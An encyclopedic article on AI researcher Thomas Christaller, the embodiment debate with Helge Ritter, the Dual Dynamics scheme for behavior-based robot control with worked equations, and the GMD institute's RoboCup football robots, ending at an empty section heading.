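# Thomas Christaller and behavior-based robotics at the GMD Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems

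## From symbol processing to robots with bodies

Thomas Christaller is a German researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who spent the 1980s on programs that reason with symbols and then turned to mobile robots. He worked in behavior-based robotics, in which many simple links between sensing and acting run in parallel and no central planner decides what the robot does. He led the Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AiS) of the German National Research Center for Information Technology (GMD), a state-funded center at Sankt Augustin near Bonn. In 2001 the institute became part of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's organization for applied research. With the mathematician Herbert Jaeger he published Dual Dynamics, a scheme for writing a robot's behaviors as differential equations. His institute also entered teams of wheeled robots in the robot football competition RoboCup. This work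 rested on the general claim that software alone will never yield intelligence of the kind we know from humans.

### A career that began with symbols

Christaller studied mathematics, with physics and computer science, in Marburg and Bonn. He took his doctorate in Hamburg in 1986 and became professor of AI at Bielefeld in 1991. He was also spokesman of a German Research Foundation program on cooperating teams of mobile robots, according to a short biography in *Die Zukunft des Menschen* (2002), the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung's proceedings of a Stuttgart congress on the future of humankind.

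Christaller's early work dealt with language and expert systems, not robots. The historian Jakob Tschandl describes it in a chapter of *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, edited by Seising (2023). In Hamburg, Christaller worked on HAM-ANS, a system for handling ordinary language. At the start of 1985 he moved to the GMD to coordinate WEREX, a joint project with universities and companies that developed tools for building expert systems. The federal research ministry put 11.3 million marks into the project by the end of 1989.

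An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form and draws conclusions from it. The GMD group had built one called DEX.C3 with Ford in Cologne to find faults in a type of automatic transmission. It asked general questions and reasoned forward from the answers to a suspected fault. It then reasoned backward to the findings that would confirm that fault, and asked about them. A user could answer "perhaps" or "unknown", and the program converted the reply into a numerical certainty factor. The Ford specialist who had helped build it judged its diagnoses correct. Jürgen Walther, a member of the group, admitted in 1985 that nobody yet knew how well it would work in everyday use, or whether a layman could use it to diagnose faults as well as a specialist.

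The group's other large project, BABYLON, was a tool for building expert systems. It provided the software for reasoning with objects, rules and logic, and a developer added the knowledge. WEREX was based on BABYLON. When the head of the group left in 1987 to sell the software through his own company, Christaller succeeded him.

In August 1986 Christaller and his colleague Katharina Morik took part in talks with the ministry about a planned national AI center. The AI researchers objected that expert systems were not really central to their field, and that the plan left out central areas such as vision, robotics and knowledge representation. The objection looks like a hint of the later turn to robotics, but Tschandl suspects that it may have been partly tactical, a way to keep the new center from becoming too applied.

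Christaller said in Stuttgart in July 2002 that the pure software route had proved to be a dead end about ten years earlier. This puts the turn to robots around 1992, soon after he took the Bielefeld chair. He named no single event that caused it. By December 1997 he and Jaeger had written up their robot control scheme, still with an address in the AI unit of another GMD institute rather than at AiS.

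### Why the brain seemed not to matter

Symbolic AI builds intelligence as a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. In DEX.C3, the symbols stood for findings and faults in a gearbox. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American founders of AI, gave the approach its theoretical justification in their physical symbol system hypothesis of 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine, made of any material, that stores structures of symbols and produces new structures from them. Newell and Simon held that such a system has all the means needed for general intelligent action, and that anything capable of such action will turn out, when examined, to be a physical symbol system.

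Christaller retold the reasoning in his Stuttgart talk. A program can run on very different computers if each has certain general properties, so a programmer can ignore the particular chip and disk. By this reasoning, the human brain is the biological carrier of intelligence and has general properties comparable to those of computer hardware, so AI researchers can ignore the brain too and work only on the program.

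The third step bears the load. That programs can move from one computer to another is a fact about machines that engineers designed for the purpose. Whether intelligence sits in a brain in the same detachable way is exactly what needs showing, and the comparison assumes it. (Even among computers the detachment could be laborious. Tschandl reports that the BABYLON prototype ran for a long time only on special machines made for the programming language LISP, and that Christaller thought the project had underestimated the work of moving it.)

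Christaller also presented a friendlier version of the same idea, from a textbook by the American researcher Matt Ginsberg. Birds fly, but they also court, lay eggs and build nests. Aircraft designers worked out which of these traits have nothing to do with flying and left them out. On this view, AI researchers should likewise identify which human abilities contribute nothing to intelligence. Ginsberg's example was that people are good at being people. Christaller promised his audience that he would return to this point, and much of his case amounts to arguing that this ability can't be left out.

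### Brooks's alternative

In the mid-1980s several researchers broke with the symbolic approach, among them Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Luc Steels in Brussels and Rolf Pfeifer in Zurich. Their reasons were largely practical. *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Maes, 1993) compared the two approaches point by point. A typical symbolic system had one advanced skill, such as chess or medical diagnosis, and interacted with the world only through a user who described a problem in symbols and carried out the answer. When engineers put such a system inside a robot, they added a perception module before it and an execution module after it. These robots tended to be slow, because they had to run through the whole sequence before responding to any change in their surroundings, and they failed in situations that differed only slightly from the expected ones.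 Engineers also found it hard to connect the internal symbols to ambiguous sensor readings, and even harder to write a complete model of the surroundings by hand.

Shakey, the mobile robot of the Stanford Research Institute, had served as a test bed for symbolic planning long before Brooks. He changed the place of the body in the theory. In *Robotik*, a German survey chapter that cites work up to 1999, Burgard, Christaller and Knoll give the thesis that intelligence in nature never occurs without a body, so its embedding in one is fundamental, and that this embedding consists of feedback loops between sensing and moving, built one upon another. This thesis is usually called embodiment. It came with a demand that nobody simplify the robot's surroundings so much that they become predictable. Brooks thought that language, expert knowledge and reasoning would be "pretty simple once the essence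 of being and reacting are available", because evolution had spent most of its time on being and reacting.

His method for building such robots, the subsumption architecture, stacks complete skills in layers. Every layer reads the sensors directly and can produce motor commands. In a wheeled robot, for example, the lowest layer drives straight ahead and steers away from nearby obstacles. Once this layer works on its own, the engineer adds a second that looks for a lamp and sends a heading to one input of the first, replacing the default value "straight ahead". The robot then drives toward the lamp while the lower layer continues to avoid obstacles. If the upper layer stops sending headings, the robot no longer seeks the lamp but still avoids obstacles. A higher layer can also block an output of a lower one for a fixed time. The engineer leaves the lower layers nearly unchanged, so each stage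 yields a working robot.

Each layer contains small modules, and each module is a finite automaton (a device that steps between a limited number of states) with a clock and a few variables. Brooks's six-legged walking machine Genghis had 57 modules in eight layers, spread over four small processors, and carried its own power supply. It walked safely over uneven ground, which Burgard and his co-authors found impressive and convincing.

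They also show how a robot can behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. If one control loop steers a robot away from obstacles and another steers it toward them, the robot follows walls when the loops are well tuned. The tuning takes care, as their example of a small robot built from a toy construction kit shows. An infrared echo on the right brakes the left wheel, so the robot veers left, and an echo on the left brakes the right wheel. When the robot approaches an obstacle head-on, the two reactions can cancel each other and the robot drives into it. A third sensor in the middle solves this by strengthening the turn toward the side with the weaker echo.

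### What Christaller took from Brooks, and what he doubted

Jaeger and Christaller (1997), in *Dual Dynamics*, called the behavior-based approach "very fertile" and built on it. Like other behavior-based schemes, theirs has no global control and arranges behaviors in levels. They complained that the field lacked formal theory. Designers sorted behaviors into levels by intuition, which hampered them as robots acquired more behaviors.

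According to the survey chapter, engineers could build systems of twenty to forty simple behaviors. Beyond that, the behaviors affected one another so much that any change had uncontrollable effects on those already present. Learning methods, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, had not overcome this limit. Burgard and colleagues thought nobody had a convincing answer to how to get from forty behaviors to thousands or millions. They considered it worse than naive to expect a direct path from a six-legged walker, or from robots that collect tea lights, to the brain of a primate. They also described Brooks's further thesis, that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation of knowledge, as highly contested. Christaller was one of the chapter's three authors, so one cannot attribute every sentence to him, but the chapter shows that he knew about these problems when he joined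 the movement.

Brooks's most ambitious robot, Cog, gave Christaller further grounds for caution. Cog was a humanoid torso that sat on a table at MIT. Brooks wanted it to live among people and learn by watching their ordinary movements. Christaller told the Stuttgart audience in 2002 that Cog had not learned this way. The researchers had to program every movement with great care, and a good control program was hard to write. The survey chapter had already noted that little had been published about Cog's programming, and had raised the question of whether the layered method would still work with the added complexity.

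### The Stuttgart argument

Christaller gave his talk at a congress on 8 and 9 July 2002, to an audience that included many people from outside the field. He started from the premise that anyone who wants to build artificial intelligence must first settle what natural intelligence is. He said that natural intelligence is tied to living organisms. Nobody has observed it in a dead organism or apart from a biological body.

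This observation is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on a body. Ginsberg's example of aircraft illustrates the gap. Before people built balloons, they had seen sustained flight only in living things, yet flight doesn't require a living body. Christaller needed a reason to think that intelligence requires a body, as a bird's flight requires wings, and that the two don't merely occur together, as flight and nest-building do in birds.

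Christaller looked to evolution for the origin of intelligence. He remarked that engineers rarely ask why a capacity exists, but that the question is central in biology because each form of life develops out of earlier ones. Whatever humans can do now must have been present in some basic form in their ancestors. He proposed that intelligence arose as animals acquired more possible behaviors and more complicated personal relationships, and so had to predict one another. On that account, researchers who start with abstract reasoning skip the social life it rests on.

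Christaller drew a parallel with childhood, quoting Karl Grammer, who had studied kindergarten children for some twelve years and described them as social engineers. Grammer wrote that they spend most of their time tending relationships and try above all to make their surroundings predictable. He saw the child's world as the precondition of the adult's, not just a copy of it. Christaller concluded that AI had begun at the top end of intelligence and neglected the preconditions. He considered it a great mistake to have taken chess for the height of human intelligence and missed that the real height is what children learn in kindergarten.

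Christaller said that for many years AI researchers, himself included, had treated intelligence as purely a software problem. He said this approach would not produce systems that were intelligent in the sense in which we understand intelligence in humans. Robots might offer a physical basis roughly comparable to our own, but that work had only just begun. He gave the example of Honda's humanoid Asimo, which could walk and could climb stairs very slowly, though at many demonstrations a person seemed to be steering it by remote control.

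### Ritter's objection

Helge Ritter, a specialist in neural computation and a colleague of Christaller's at Bielefeld, replied at the same congress and agreed with much of it. He said that AI had reversed the order of evolution by starting with chess and logic and coming to sensing and movement last. Nerve cells appeared some 500 million years ago, language perhaps 300,000 years ago, and mathematics around 6000 BC, while the first written evidence of chess dates from about AD 500.

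But Ritter concluded from the same sequence that skills which evolved late, such as reasoning, need not be especially hard. Perception and coordinated movement took many tens of millions of years to evolve, while reasoning took very little time. In his view, people find reasoning hard because their brains have had so little time to adapt to it. If that is right, engineers would not have to follow evolution's order, and a machine might do well at mathematics without first mastering what a toddler can do.

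He openly disagreed with Christaller about virtual reality, which he described as a habitat for machines that has no counterpart in nature. A three-dimensional simulation can imitate facial expressions as well as a head built from motors and artificial skin, perhaps better. A simulated robot that mounts a simulated wheel on a simulated car does useful work, because manufacturers use such trials to prepare real production lines. Engineers can rebuild a simulated robot quickly and copy it at almost no cost, without worrying about batteries, motors or wear, so such robots would develop much faster than physical ones. With cameras attached, they could also see the physical world.

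A defender of embodiment could argue that Ritter's simulated robot still has a body of a sort, in surroundings that act on it. That argument doesn't apply to his next example, programs that search the internet, which have no body, real or simulated, and don't need one for their work. Ritter called the "information robot" the real challenge. He said such machines might one day help people sift large amounts of material and quickly assemble new structures of knowledge, much as construction machines had sped up building. He did not promise that this would produce human intelligence, and he thought it somewhat naive to believe that such intelligence depends mainly on having enough fast processors.

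### The claim in 2026

Software without a body has since proved famous mathematical conjectures and now does a large amount of paid computer work. If Christaller's dead end meant that software alone would fall short of difficult intellectual achievements, he was wrong. Ritter was more accurate. These results fit his picture of machines that help build new structures of knowledge, and his suggestion that reasoning may be easier to achieve than its late arrival in evolution implies. But he was too cautious in expecting machines to overtake people only at narrow tasks.

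Physical skill has also improved, from a low base. Fraunhofer's *Thoughtful machines* (2024) described a Tesla robot, Optimus, that could lift a raw egg out of its carton and put it in an egg cooker, though it still wobbled when it walked. Boston Dynamics' Atlas could turn a somersault, and a household robot from Karlsruhe could open doors. All this is far beyond the Asimo of 2002, but these are separate feats, and a child of kindergarten age can manage most of the everyday ones. In March 2026, at the Science Media Center press briefing *Stand der Robotikforschung in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), the moderator first asked the roboticist Tamim Asfour what role autonomous robots should play in everyday life in the future. The reference to the future is only a moderator's wording, but it fits a technology that most households do not yet have.

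Christaller could reply with views he already held. He spoke of intelligence as we understand it in humans, and in 2002 he had already refused to treat chess as the model case. Proving even a famous conjecture is closer to playing chess than to what children do in kindergarten. On this reading, machines have advanced very far on the kind of task where he said AI should not have started.

The reply narrows the forecast from what software can achieve to what sort of intelligence it can have. The hard case is then conversation rather than mathematics, because Christaller placed human intelligence in people's dealings with one another, and programs without bodies now talk with people all day. A defender might answer that these programs learned from texts written by people with bodies, childhoods and neighbors, and so acquired embodied experience secondhand. That may well be true, but it would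 still mean that a system can use such experience without having a body of its own.

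## How Dual Dynamics controls a robot

Jaeger and Christaller wanted a theory that would let engineers add behaviors to a robot without losing track of how the behaviors affect one another. Their scheme, Dual Dynamics (DD), treats each behavior as a dynamical system, which consists of a few quantities, such as motor speeds, and equations that describe how fast each one changes at every moment. The robot's computer can run these equations directly as its control program.

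A robot can still be hard to understand when its behaviors are written as equations. In *Modulated Modules*, Jaeger gave the example of a point that circles steadily around a fixed center. He then let the center move around a small circle at the same rate. The point now spirals outward forever, although one would expect it to stay within a limited area. An engineer who designs forward motion and obstacle avoidance separately and then connects them can get a similar surprise. Much of DD therefore consists of restrictions on how behaviors may influence one another.

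The scheme seems to be mainly Jaeger's work. He joined Christaller's robot team as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the University of Groningen's page *Herbert Jaeger*. In 1996, a year before the joint paper, he described the method under his own name in a tutorial for students. In *The Dual Dynamics Design Scheme for Behavior-based Robots*, Jaeger thanked Christaller and Luc Steels for "providing the material and theoretic substrate" of the work.

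### Eagles, gliders and modes

Jaeger and Christaller started from the observation that eagles attack gliders in the breeding season but at other times cooperate with them in searching for rising air. The glider is the same in both cases, so something inside the eagle must differ. Jaeger and Christaller called this kind of stable overall state a mode. An animal or robot responds differently to the same signal depending on its mode.

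Jaeger and Christaller thought that an internal quantity, such as the level of a hormone, was not enough to explain whether an eagle attacks or cooperates. They said that eagles do one or the other. If behavior simply followed a hormone that rises gradually, an eagle should sometimes do something halfway between attacking and cooperating, or switch rapidly between the two.

They therefore modeled a change of mode as a bifurcation, a change in the kind of behavior a system shows when some quantity, called a control parameter, passes a critical value. In an electronic circuit, for example, a steady oscillation can start suddenly when the voltage passes a threshold, and it can continue undisturbed as the voltage rises a good deal further. The hormone still matters in this model, as a control parameter that can vary for a long time with little visible effect and then tip the animal into another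 mode. Sensory input can also act as a control parameter, as when a person falls off a ship and at once starts behaving very differently.

The evidence about eagles is weak, since it comes from a 1975 book by J. von Kalckreuth, and Jaeger and Christaller gave no measurements of how eagles switch modes. This matters less for robots, because an engineer can build distinct modes into a robot whether or not eagles have them. A football robot that hesitates between attack and defense does little to help its team. In *Behavior engineering with “dual dynamics” models and design tools* (1999), Bredenfeld, Christaller and colleagues wrote that their robots either defend or attack and don't change gradually from one to the other.

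### What to do, and whether to do it

Elementary behaviors, such as turning left or kicking, form the lowest level of a Dual Dynamics system, and only they can drive the motors. Each has two parts, which gave the scheme its name. The target dynamics calculates what the motors should do if the behavior is active. The activation dynamics calculates how active the behavior is, as a number between 0 and 1.

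*A Framework for Plan Execution in Behavior-Based Robots*, by Hertzberg, Jaeger and colleagues, gives the target dynamics for an imaginary two-wheeled robot that drives toward a sound beacon. Full speed is 1, and φ is the beacon's direction, from −1 for directly right to 1 for directly left. With no obstacles near, the left wheel's speed moves toward ½(1 − φ) and the right wheel's toward ½(1 + φ). If the beacon is straight ahead, both wheels approach half speed. If it is directly to the left, the left wheel slows to a stop, the right wheel speeds up to 1, and the robot turns left. Further terms steer the robot away from obstacles and stop it at the beacon.

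Jaeger and Christaller didn't allow bifurcations in the target dynamics, and a designer can use this restriction to decide what counts as one elementary behavior. A simple wheeled robot on a flat floor always turns left in much the same way, so it needs only one behavior for turning left. A walking machine may need quite different movements on different surfaces, in which case each movement gets its own behavior. The target dynamics also stays the same in every mode. In Jaeger's example, walking to food is the same kind of walking as walking to a mate, so the engineer has to write it only once.

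The activation dynamics change with the mode. A robot that needs to recharge should turn left when it detects the charging station on its left. When the same robot is working, it should ignore the station and turn left toward a task. The broader behaviors "recharge" and "work" belong to the next level up. They set the mode but have no direct access to the motors.

### The two equations

In slightly simplified notation, the activation of an elementary behavior obeys

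da/dt = A₁T₁ + A₂T₂ + … + AₘTₘ − k·a·(1 − A₁)²(1 − A₂)² … (1 − Aₘ)²

Here a is the behavior's activation and da/dt is its rate of change. A₁ to Aₘ are the activations of the m behaviors on the next level up. For each mode, the designer writes a law T that gives the rate at which a should rise or fall. This law can depend on a, sensor readings and the behavior's target values. When A₁ is close to 1 and the other A's are close to 0, only T₁ has much effect, so the designer can write the laws one at a time and add another when the robot gets a new mode.

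The last part of the equation is the decay term, which brings a down to 0 when all the A's are 0. The positive constant k sets the speed of the decay. Without this term, the right side of the equation would be 0 once all the A's fell to 0, so a would stop changing and a behavior could stay on after the robot no longer needed it. Each factor (1 − A)² is 1 when its A is 0 and 0 when its A is 1, so one fully active higher-level behavior is enough to cancel the decay.

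A second equation connects the behavior to a motor:

du/dt = K·a·(g − z)

The signal to the motor is u, the target value from the target dynamics is g, and the motor's estimated current state is z. The constant K sets how strongly the controller corrects a difference between g and z. Suppose a wheel turns at 20 centimeters per second and the target is 60. At full activation the controller corrects the gap of 40 at full strength, at half activation it corrects it at half strength, and at zero activation it does nothing.

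Jaeger warned against running behaviors at half strength. If the target keeps changing, a half-active behavior follows it late and poorly, and the movement is hard to explain from the equations. He advised designers to keep activations close to 0 or 1 and to let only one behavior control a motor at a time, though he conceded that this might not give the best performance. He also noted that in the programming language used on the Brussels robots, a motor keeps its last setting until a behavior changes it. If every behavior switched off, the robot would keep driving, so the motor also needs a decay term.

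### What a higher level may pass down

Under DD's "iron rule", as Jaeger and Christaller called it, the only input a behavior receives from a higher level is the set of activations A in its activation equation. A higher level changes the conditions under which lower behaviors switch themselves on. It can't order a particular action, and unlike a layer in Brooks's robots, it can't override a lower level's inputs or outputs. A behavior can receive any input from elsewhere, including the sensors and other behaviors on the same level.

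The higher level also has to change more slowly than the one below it. The mathematics of bifurcations treats control parameters as constants, so it applies only if they hardly change while the system they control is settling. Designers can use this difference in speed as a formal way to sort behaviors into levels. Kobialka and Jaeger report in *Experiences Using the Dynamical System Paradigm for Programming RoboCup Robots* that the control program of the later football robots ran 50 times a second. Switching between higher-level behaviors took about 70 cycles, or 1.4 seconds, while switching between elementary ones took 3 to 15 cycles, or at most 0.3 seconds.

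Jaeger and Christaller said that the elementary level would continue to work even if someone cut off the higher levels, but their equation supports this only in part. If the higher activations stay at their last values, the robot remains in its current mode and keeps reacting to its sensors. If they drop to 0, every T term disappears, the decay term takes over, and all the elementary behaviors governed this way switch off. In the football robots, a permanent "root" mode partly solved this problem for behaviors needed in every situation, such as keeping the ball in view.

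### A bumper and a stuck ball

Bredenfeld and colleagues illustrated the scheme with a protective reflex called bumpRetract, which normally makes the robot back off when its front bumper hits something. When the robot charges forward with the ball, the ball keeps hitting the bumper, but the robot should not back off because it would lose the ball. When it is trying to free a ball stuck against a wall or between other robots, it should back off, because pushing would wedge the ball in further. The robot needs these opposite reactions even though its sensors detect the same thing in both cases, a pressed bumper with the ball straight ahead.

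Two higher-level behaviors, charge and freeBall, make the difference. With a for the activation of bumpRetract, the equation is

da/dt = charge·T₁ + freeBall·T₂ + … + decay

The 1999 paper doesn't give T₁ and T₂. The simplest choice, invented here for illustration, is T₁ = 0 − a and T₂ = 1 − a while the ball presses the bumper. The first law pulls the activation toward 0 and the second pulls it toward 1. The example also assumes that k is 1 and that no other higher-level behavior is active. The activation comes to rest where da/dt is 0.

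The scheme works as intended when either charge or freeBall is 1 and the other is 0. If charge is 1, the decay term vanishes and da/dt = −a, so the activation settles at 0 and the robot keeps pushing the ball. If freeBall is 1, da/dt = 1 − a, so the activation settles at 1 and the robot backs off.

When charge and freeBall are both 0.5, the two laws contribute −0.5a and 0.5(1 − a), and the decay term is −a × 0.25 × 0.25, or −0.0625a. Together they give da/dt = 0.5 − 1.0625a, so the activation settles at about 0.47. The robot would try to back off at a little under half strength, the kind of in-between response that modes were supposed to exclude. With charge at 0.75 and freeBall at 0.25, the activation settles at 0.24, and with the two values exchanged, it settles at 0.72.

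For every mixture there is exactly one resting value, and it moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as freeBall takes over from charge, so this is not a bifurcation in the strict sense. Jaeger and Christaller wrote that handing control from one law to another will "typically" produce one, but with linear laws like these it doesn't. Jaeger had been more careful in the tutorial, where he noted that mathematicians have no neat definition of a bifurcation for systems with changing outside input. He advised caution in using the word around mathematicians, but said physicists would understand. He also allowed mixed modes, though he thought designers should usually prevent them.

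### Two ways to get a sharp switch

One remedy is a nonlinear law. Kobialka and Jaeger used this equation in the football robots:

da/dt = a(1 − a)(a − 0.5) + F₁(a + 0.1)(1 − a) − F₂·a(1.1 − a)

The force F₁ switches the behavior on, and the force F₂ switches it off. (The paper prints "+ 0.5" in the first term, which must be a slip, because the text and graph require a minus sign.) When both forces are 0, an activation below 0.5 sinks to 0 and one above 0.5 rises to 1. A weak force has to act for several cycles before the behavior switches, so a single false sensor reading has little effect. For an emergency such as a collision, the designer can make the force strong so that the robot reacts almost at once.

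To apply this equation to the bumper example, let freeBall be F₁ and charge be F₂, again purely for illustration. At full charge the activation still settles at 0, and at full freeBall it still settles at 1. With both at 0.5, however, it settles at either 0.11 or 0.89, depending on where it started. Suppose the robot begins in charge mode and freeBall slowly takes over, with the two always adding up to 1. The resting activation gradually rises to about 0.25. When freeBall passes roughly 0.55, that resting value disappears and the activation climbs to about 0.92. If charge then slowly takes over again, the activation doesn't drop until freeBall falls below about 0.45. This is a real bifurcation, and the gap between the two thresholds keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the modes are nearly balanced.

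If both forces exceed 1.25, they outweigh the first term and the activation settles at 0.5 again. The robots avoided this when their on and off conditions didn't hold at the same time.

The other remedy is to make the higher-level activations switch sharply, so that they rarely stay near 0.5. Jaeger's tutorial shows how to do this for a robot that must choose between working and recharging. Each option first gets what he called a "vote". The vote for work rises with the battery level, and the vote for recharging rises as the battery drains, with extra weight when the station is close or the battery is nearly empty. An S-shaped function then turns the difference between the votes into the final activations.

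The steepness of this function determines how sharp the choice is. If the battery is 55 percent full and nothing else affects the votes, work gets 0.55 and recharge gets 0.45. With a slope of 1 at the middle of the function, work ends up at about 0.60 and recharge at 0.40. With a slope of 10, the values are about 0.98 and 0.02. If charge and freeBall competed in this way, even the linear laws for bumpRetract would give a fairly clean switch, except when the votes were almost equal.

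Both remedies fit within DD, but neither follows from its basic equation, so the designer has to know that a sharp switch is necessary and build it in.

### The test on Black Knight

Jaeger first tried the scheme on Black Knight, a small two-wheeled robot built largely from Lego at the AI laboratory of the Free University of Brussels (VUB). The laboratory's arena modeled an ecosystem. To simulate fighting parasites, robots had to drive up to boxes that gave off flickering red light and push against them. They also had to return in time to a charging station marked by a white lamp. They navigated with simple light sensors, although the lighting ranged from direct morning sun to distant lamps at night.

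Jaeger rebuilt a set of behaviors that many of the laboratory's robots already had. He specified them in about 50 differential equations, which took a week. Programming and debugging took 10 days. Testing and fine-tuning, usually the longest part of such a job, took only 2 more days. In almost every case he could locate the fault in the control system from the robot's incorrect movements. Jaeger was new to practical robotics, and the time included learning the basics of the programming language C and getting over what the paper calls the "platonic misconception" that reliable sensor readings exist.

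The test shows that DD can run a real robot under awkward conditions, and that a beginner in practical robotics can get it working in under three weeks. It doesn't show that DD is faster than other methods, because nobody built the same behaviors on the same robot in another way for comparison. The paper also gives no figures for how well Black Knight performed. The beginner was one of DD's inventors, so he knew the equations as well as anyone, and he had help from a laboratory where similar robots already worked.

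The field had been stuck for some years at a limit on the number of behaviors, and Jaeger and Christaller hoped DD might take it past that limit. Black Knight couldn't test this because its behaviors were standard ones that engineers had already managed without DD.

Other groups found the scheme usable. Behnke, Frötschl and colleagues, in *Using hierarchical dynamical systems to control reactive behavior*, adopted it at the Free University of Berlin for a team of small football robots. They added a third part that they found missing, which combines fast sensor readings into slower, more lasting impressions. A defense, for example, should line up according to where the opposing attackers have mostly been over the last minute or so, not according to a single snapshot. Behnke and Stückler (2008), in *Hierarchical Reactive Control for Humanoid Soccer Robots*, later extended this design to two-legged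 robots, which won both humanoid football competitions at RoboCup 2007. This is good evidence that the basic idea was sound, but the design by then had many more levels and much else that the original lacked, so one can't say how much of the success was due to DD.

### What the scheme leaves to the designer

Jaeger and Christaller admitted in the 1997 paper that DD organizes a whole system of behaviors but gives little guidance on designing any one of them. In the bumper example, it provides places for T₁ and T₂ but doesn't say what to put there. Two years later Bredenfeld and colleagues still had no general method for writing these laws, although some standard forms were emerging in their daily work. They considered the way behaviors start, stop and overlap to be "only dimly understood". The designer must also choose the constants that set how fast everything happens. Hertzberg and colleagues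 called this a "hairy issue" that takes much of the designer's know-how, and left it out of their paper.

This is a serious gap, because these choices are much of the difficulty in building a robot. DD makes it easier to find the law causing trouble, but the engineer still has to think of a better one.

The second limit concerns vision. Differential equations of this kind can handle sensor input of a few numbers, such as the brightness to the left and right or the state of a bumper, but a video image consists of many thousands. Jaeger and Christaller said that their format excluded such input. The football robots did use cameras, but a separate commercial system picked out the ball and the goals by color.

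## The institute's football robots and other mobile machines

Christaller's institute competed in RoboCup's middle-size league from 1998, first as GMD-Robots and later as AIS-Robots, and programmed its players with Dual Dynamics. Robots in this league carry their own sensors and computers, and nobody steers them during play. According to the website of IJCAI (1999), the international AI conference held alongside that year's RoboCup in Stockholm, 21 teams took part. Each could field up to five robots, about 50 centimeters across, on a field 9 meters by 5.

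### Why football

The charging station in the Brussels arena stayed in one place, but on a football field the ball rolls, other robots get in the way, and the right direction for a kick keeps changing. A robot also needs many actions that affect one another, such as chasing the ball, protecting its own goal and backing away from a collision. Bredenfeld and colleagues gave these as reasons why football called for several branches of robotics at once. They added that such robots are redesigned many times, with changes to both hardware and software.

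Kobialka and Jaeger added that a faster robot has to decide sooner on worse information. A slow robot can stop and wait until its sensors give a clear picture, but a football robot that waits loses the ball. When it drives faster, its cameras and distance sensors become less accurate and more often report objects that don't exist.

Engineers would normally divide such a machine into subsystems, give each to a specialist and define exactly what information passes between them. Bredenfeld and his co-authors doubted that this would work well for a robot in constant motion. Such a robot has to turn a continuous stream of sensor readings into a continuous stream of movement, rather than choose finished actions from a list. The team found it hard to see how subsystems could do this while hiding most of their workings from one another. They also doubted that the people building the robot could keep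 their work so separate, since they needed to understand and use what their colleagues designed.

This is a reasonable worry, but they didn't show that modular robots fail. They admitted that "integrated" was as vague as "modular", and that a group of specialists needs some division of labor. DD itself lets a higher level pass down only a set of activations, which is very little information. It is integrated mostly because behaviors are free to read the sensors and one another's activations.

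### The machines

The 1999 robots each had two driven wheels, one PC and three microcontrollers, which are small computers for jobs such as running motors. Infrared sensors detected obstacles at a distance, and a ring of bumper switches registered contact. The robot estimated how far it had traveled by counting its wheel turns. Its camera covered 33 degrees to each side, so most of the field was out of view at any moment. The robot had no device for holding the ball and hit it with a flat front, relying on it to bounce off as in billiards. A third-generation robot from 1999 is 50 centimeters high, 47 wide and 50 deep, according to *Fußball-Roboter der RoboCup Middle Size League*, a catalog entry from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum in Paderborn.

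Color tracking got around DD's difficulty with camera images by supplying two numbers that an equation can easily use, the distance and direction of the ball. *Kickende Computer*, a 2002 German magazine article by Bredenfeld and Weigel, explains how this worked on the later robots. The camera turned to keep the red patch of the ball in the middle of the image. The robot looked up the height of the patch's lower edge in a table to find the distance, and the angle of the camera mount gave the direction.

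The vision method depended on a field with a red ball, one yellow goal and one blue goal. Even then, a change in lighting could disrupt it, and before a match developers often lay on the floor in front of a robot to recalibrate its vision. Brooks had demanded that nobody make a robot's surroundings too predictable. Movement on the RoboCup field was unpredictable enough to meet this demand, but the colors were hardly unpredictable.

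By September 2001 the robots could turn their cameras through a full circle and kick with a pneumatic device set between two fingers that guided the ball. Bredenfeld, Becanovic and colleagues (2002), in *GMD-Robots*, wrote that the team did not maintain a global model of the field. But each robot estimated its own position from its wheels and a gyroscope. Because wheels slip and robots bump into one another, it corrected the estimate with a statistical method called Monte Carlo localization. The computer keeps many guesses about the robot's position and moves each one as the robot moves, with some random variation. It then replaces guesses that don't fit the camera's view of the two goals.

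The behaviors used these positions. BehindBall, for example, switched on when the ball lay between the robot and its own goal, and off when the robot was more than a meter behind the ball. These robots therefore departed from at least the strict form of Brooks's thesis that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation. The goalkeeper, which had a simpler job, kept a fixed distance from the back of the goal and a certain angle to the ball, and a homing behavior brought it back if an opponent knocked it away.

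The robots were in their sixth generation by 2002, and only the bare aluminum chassis survived from the original design. By then the institute's robot was also on sale.

### Kicking a moving ball

To qualify for the 1999 competition, teams had to submit a video of a robot finding a stationary ball and scoring without opponents. Bredenfeld and colleagues made the task harder by letting the ball roll. The robot had to hit it at a suitable angle, speed and place, with only a rough estimate of where the ball was and how it was moving.

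The published run is a simulation made at an early stage with the mathematics program Mathematica. The ball starts in a corner at the robot's own end and rolls at 95 centimeters per second. The robot starts in a corner at the opponent's end, on the wrong side of the ball, and can't detect it.

The robot begins in search mode with a behavior called whirl, which alternates between driving straight ahead and turning in circles. This preset pattern uses no sensor readings. After half a turn to the left, the ball comes into view and the robot switches to a mode called challenge1, in which four other behaviors can become active.

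The first behavior, behindBall, drives the robot at full speed toward its own goal until it is well behind the ball. Next, turnToBall turns the robot toward where the ball should be. The position behavior predicts the ball's path, evaluates possible positions and drives the robot to one from which it can kick the ball into the goal. Finally, kick drives the robot into the ball at a speed that should make the ball bounce toward the goal.

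The permanent root mode includes two more behaviors, fixateBall and noSelfGoal. During the run, fixateBall switches on twice to keep the ball in view for about a second, long enough to collect the images needed for a useful estimate of the ball's movement. noSelfGoal switches on briefly to prevent an own goal, but it has no effect because the robot is already going to miss the ball.

Each behavior's activation equation contains its own conditions for switching on and off, so no central program works through this sequence. The end of the position behavior can trigger kick, but kick can also start on its own if the ball is roughly in line with the goal. The designers made the change from position to kick fairly slow so that one movement would blend into the other. Obstacle avoidance suppresses most other behaviors when necessary.

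The run shows that local conditions can produce a sensible sequence without a script. But it is a single success in simulation, and the paper gives no success rate for either simulated or real robots. The paper also claims that the task lay "well beyond the powers of classical approaches to motor control", but it doesn't compare the results with any such approach.

### One model for the simulator and the robot

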